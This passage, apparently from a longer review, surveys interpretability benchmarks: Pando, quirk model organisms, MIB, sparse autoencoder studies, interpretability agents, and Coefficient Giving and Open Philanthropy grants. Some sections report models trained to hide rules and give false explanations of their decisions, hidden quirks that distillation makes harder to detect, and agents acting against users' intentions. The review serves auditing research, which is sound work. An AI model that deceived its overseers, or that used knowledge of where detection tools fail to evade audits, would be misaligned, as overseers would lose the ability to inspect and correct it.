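Only relevance patching and plain gradients, which both estimate how much each field influenced the decision, reliably helped. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, made almost no difference. When the model's explanations of its decisions were truthful, asking for them worked better than any tool.

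The gain from relevance patching looks smaller next to another baseline, a simple program by Zhong and colleagues that takes a vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples. With false explanations, the program scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching, without looking inside the model. But its design relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

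Relevance patching was more clearly useful for finding which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (57% for the 1/2 and 2/3 in the earlier example). Without explanation training, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. The agents often found the right fields but got the exact cutoffs wrong.

They also examined the tools' outputs directly to check whether the agents were just bad at using the tools. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation in a field's score came from whether the field was part of the rule. With the logit lens, 2% came from whether the field was part of the rule and 47% from which field was being scored. Scores from sparse autoencoders were no better than chance at separating the fields in the rule from the others.

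Zhong and colleagues argue that these failures are informative because the setting is easy. The rules are short and every relevant field appears by name in the input, so a tool that fails here is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Gupta and colleagues make much the same argument for InterpBench. This is reasonable, but only if the artificial setting is easier in every way that matters to the tool. The small gradients in InterpBench may be a counterexample. In Pando, the sparse autoencoders came from the ordinary Gemma 2, before anyone had trained a rule into it, so they may have had no feature for the new rule. That would still be a problem for an auditor who relied on ready-made tools, but it would make the failure weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders in general.

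### The same behaviour from different training

Pando trained all its rules into the model in a similar way, and the training method matters a great deal. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. (They acknowledge a direct grant from Coefficient Giving but don't mention the 2025 call.) They started from two small language models and used seven training methods. Most of these added the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, documents describing the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers. Some versions mixed in unrelated data. The most realistic method repeated a stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into the data.

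A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four tools, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the starting model. The realistic method often made quirks harder to find. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

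Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The rate was 5.6% for models distilled from models that had learned from pairs of answers. The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, and that a distilled model doesn't inherit these traces.

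Random variation probably doesn't explain the differences. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed little, but this check is limited because the cake quirk was hard to find anyway. All the models were also very small, and a harmless quirk may not behave like deception.

These results support the claim that Pando's setting is easy, because a behaviour added to a finished model is often easier to find than one produced by more realistic training. They also mean that Pando's ranking of tools might change with a different training method. The failure of sparse autoencoders looks a little more general, since Szablewski and colleagues got so little from them that they left them out of the main results.

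They recommend that benchmark builders use several training methods and starting models, match how often the behaviour appears, and give little weight to any single model's result. They also recommend including distilled models, particularly those whose teachers learned from pairs of answers. When the teacher was a finished model that had learned the quirk this way, activation oracles identified the quirk 6.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the realistic method. The distilled models were also much cheaper to make. The realistic method needs a model whose original training data is public, which is true of only one of their two starting models.

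## What was funded, and what has come of it?

There appears to be no public record of a grant for interpretability benchmarks under the call. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a list of the call's grantees. Its grant pages give a broad focus area, usually "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and rarely mention a call, so a benchmark grant could be public but unrecognisable. Three grants that Open Philanthropy listed in 2025 have "benchmark" in the title: $680,000 to Daniel Kang for research on AI benchmarks, $70,000 to Epoch to improve FrontierMath (a mathematics test for AI), and $37,000 to SecureBio. None of these titles mentions interpretability.

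### Who received money

The funder's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That figure covers all the team's grants, not just those from this call, whose total doesn't seem to be public.

Two grants have been publicly linked to the call, though neither is for an interpretability benchmark. TDAI (2025), a data analytics institute at Ohio State University, announced that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won both, but did not give the amounts. One funds a study of how computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer for someone, can act against the user's intentions even when the request is harmless. The other funds work on the limitations of transformers, including the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to conclude that B is A.

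Other grants from the same months went to work closer to interpretability, but with no stated link to the call. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a $743,500 grant to Stanford for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts, one of Geiger's co-authors on causal abstraction. The grant is dated April 2025, so it could have come from the call only if the application was very early. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* describes a three-year grant of $499,597, awarded in June 2025. Emma Pierson had used sparse autoencoders to find features of a text that predict an outcome, such as a restaurant review's star rating. The grant funds research into whether the same technique can identify what in a prompt leads an AI to give a harmful answer.

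Open Philanthropy was funding interpretability before the call. In September 2024 it recommended $737,000 over two years for Atticus Geiger's research group, to cover research, course materials and a mentorship programme. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records a grant of $116,072 in September 2023 for a postdoctoral position in David Bau's lab. Bau's research had received an earlier grant of $562,128.

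Acknowledgements in research papers add more names, but the link to the call is no clearer. The closest match is in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), where two authors thank Coefficient Giving for a "Technical AI Safety Research Grant". That sounds like the call's title but could just be a description of the grant. One of the two, I.L., is probably Isabelle Lee. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose training data includes no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish could then stand for "doctor" or for "male", and only the first would show bias. Researchers would need different inputs to tell which it is. The guide's first example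 project was to make roughly this kind of argument and build a benchmark based on it, but this is a position paper.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also thanks Open Philanthropy for funding, again without naming the call.

### MIB

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, was the most substantial interpretability benchmark of the period, but it was released too early to have come from the call. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released it in April 2025, just as applications closed. They acknowledge Open Philanthropy grants, and Geiger and Bau are both co-authors, so the funder's earlier grants may well have helped.

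MIB tests methods on ordinary language models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The others are GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the tasks:

- completing the "John and Mary" sentences;
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the question contains the answer;
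- answering school science questions;
- recalling the country, continent and language of a city (only in the track on variables).

Mueller and colleagues left out any pairing of model and task where the model got less than 75% right. They also fixed which second input supplies the activations for each patch, removing one of the choices that Miller and colleagues found could change a score. Part of the test data is private, so nobody can tune a method to it directly.

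In the first track, a method must find the circuit for a task. MIB measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the answer to the second input. Suppose this gap is 4 for the full network, −4 when every link is patched, and 2 when only the links outside the circuit are patched. Faithfulness is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and MIB computes two scores across them: CPR, the average faithfulness (higher is better), and CMD, the average distance between faithfulness and 1 (lower is better). Circuits that exaggerate the model's preference can score very well on CPR but poorly on CMD. For example, a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size gives a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5.

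Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods either estimated the importance of each link from gradients or learned which parts to switch off. A selection of the results from Arad and colleagues gives a sense of the scores. The last three columns are CMD, and the last three rows are methods that other teams later submitted:

| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Colours, Qwen 2.5 |
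|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| EAP, using averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, using another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Improved link selection | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Path scoring | – | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

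The InterpBench column compares the same methods on networks with known circuits. EAP with averages beats EAP-IG (inputs) there but is far behind it on all three real tasks. This may be partly because MIB tests circuits by patching from another input, which suits methods that estimate the effect of that patching. Still, this reversal suggests that success on InterpBench doesn't reliably predict which method will find the most faithful circuit in a language model.

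### Later results on circuits

The last three rows come from a 2025 competition that Open Philanthropy partly funded. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The hybrid ensemble averages the link scores from four methods. Improved link selection filters out links whose effect keeps changing sign, so that they seem to help on some examples and hurt on others. Arad and colleagues call the gains notable but found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric. Existing methods already had CMD scores close to zero on the easier tasks, which left little room for improvement.

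The two metrics can favour quite different circuits. On the GPT-2 name task, EAP-IG (inputs) had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores must come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 1.85 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 0.85. The best CPR on this task was 2.43, from the hybrid ensemble. The metrics probably differ because choosing only links that push towards the right answer raises CPR, while matching the full model also requires links that push the other way. CMD is therefore probably the more useful metric for understanding what the model does.

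In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), relevance patching got the best CMD on three of the five Llama 3.1 tasks and came second on the other two. It was also the most useful tool in Pando.

### Sparse autoencoders and known variables

MIB's second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a given variable, such as the continent a city is in. A method picks out part of an activation, and MIB patches only that part. If the method has found the continent variable, copying it from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia without changing its answer about the language of Paris. The score is the percentage of replacements that produce the expected result.

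The strongest of the original methods was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses examples with known correct outcomes to learn which directions in the activations carry the variable. Another approach learns a mask, a choice of which numbers to replace. Researchers can apply the mask to the model's own neurons or to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which makes for a fairly direct test of whether the autoencoder helps. Average scores for three variables in Llama 3.1 were:

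| Method | City's continent | Carrying the one in addition | Position of the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 54 | 77 |
| Mask over neurons | 68 | 47 | 66 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 38 | 58 |
| Replacing the whole activation | 53 | 35 | 46 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 | 53 | – |
| DAS with a small extra network | 83 | – | 81 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. In Arad and colleagues' results for Llama and Gemma, the average was lower with autoencoder features in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes by only a point. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovering variables that nobody has thought to look for, which MIB doesn't test.

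The last two rows are the competition's entries for this track, both from one team. The score jumps from 75 to 84, but a higher MIB score in this track doesn't always mean a better explanation. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use, and they ask for more checks that the method hasn't learned the variable itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines the related problem of causal abstraction that works through spurious pathways. One of its authors, Kyle Mahowald, acknowledges Coefficient Giving.

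A grant from Coefficient Giving to Mueller, MIB's lead author, funded *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which examines sparse autoencoders more closely. The acknowledgements don't mention the call, and the work began at a workshop in February 2025, when the call had just opened. The researchers generated sentences from a grammar so that they knew the value of four concepts, including subject area and sentiment, in each one. They then trained three types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models.

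The autoencoders did well by the usual measures. Simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly from the features, and most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. The researchers then steered the models by turning up the feature that best matched each concept, and divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on all the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84 in every setting, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect. Turning a feature up to five times its normal maximum may have made this worse.

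Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects didn't come from features interfering with each other. A benchmark that only checks whether features are cleanly separated could miss these side effects. However, there were only four concepts, and the sentences were much simpler than ordinary text.

### Can published explanations serve as the answer key?

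MIB scores how well a method locates the relevant components of a model, but not whether it can describe what a component does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried to score descriptions by comparing them with published ones. Coefficient Giving supported Mueller and three of the other authors, but the paper doesn't name the call.

They built an AI agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as patching, and wrote a description, making an average of 14.2 tool calls. Claude then sorted the components into groups with the same function, and GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched. The agent did fairly well, but so did a much simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of experimental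 results and answered in one go.

Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust the scores. Some of the published answers were doubtful, so the agent could lose marks for being right. According to one published answer, an attention head in Pythia-160M attends to the previous token, but on 150 examples of ordinary text the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. The scores also didn't account for how a system reached its answer, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new sentences.

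Memorisation was a more awkward problem, because Claude could list the attention heads in the GPT-2 name circuit and what each one does without running any experiments. For another circuit, also without experiments, it could guess an explanation similar to the published one. To see how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into its experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern in the data.

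They propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between the heads, and a good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. Suppose a head's average distance is 0.2 to its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group. Its score is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average scores were:

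| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-go system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Human groupings beat random ones every time. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones. But the test scores only the grouping, so a system could sort every head correctly, describe each group wrongly, and still get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

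Khan and colleagues used the InterpBench networks to avoid depending on human experts. They describe their benchmark as the first for agents that explain circuits.

### Later calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have issued a later call that covers interpretability benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance closed in January 2026, and the funder moved staff from it to finding and filling important gaps themselves. A call on AI for forecasting and reasoning closed the next month, and Coefficient Giving then began winding down the fund behind it. The technical safety team may still issue another call, since MATS lists writing a section of a future one as a possible task for its trainees.

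Another funder, Schmidt Sciences, chose a more specific target for a 2026 pilot programme in interpretability. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a machine-written summary on an effective altruism website. It wanted new methods to detect deceptive behaviour in language models, steer models towards truthfulness, and apply both in real use. Testing a deception detector still requires cases where it is already known whether the model is being deceptive.
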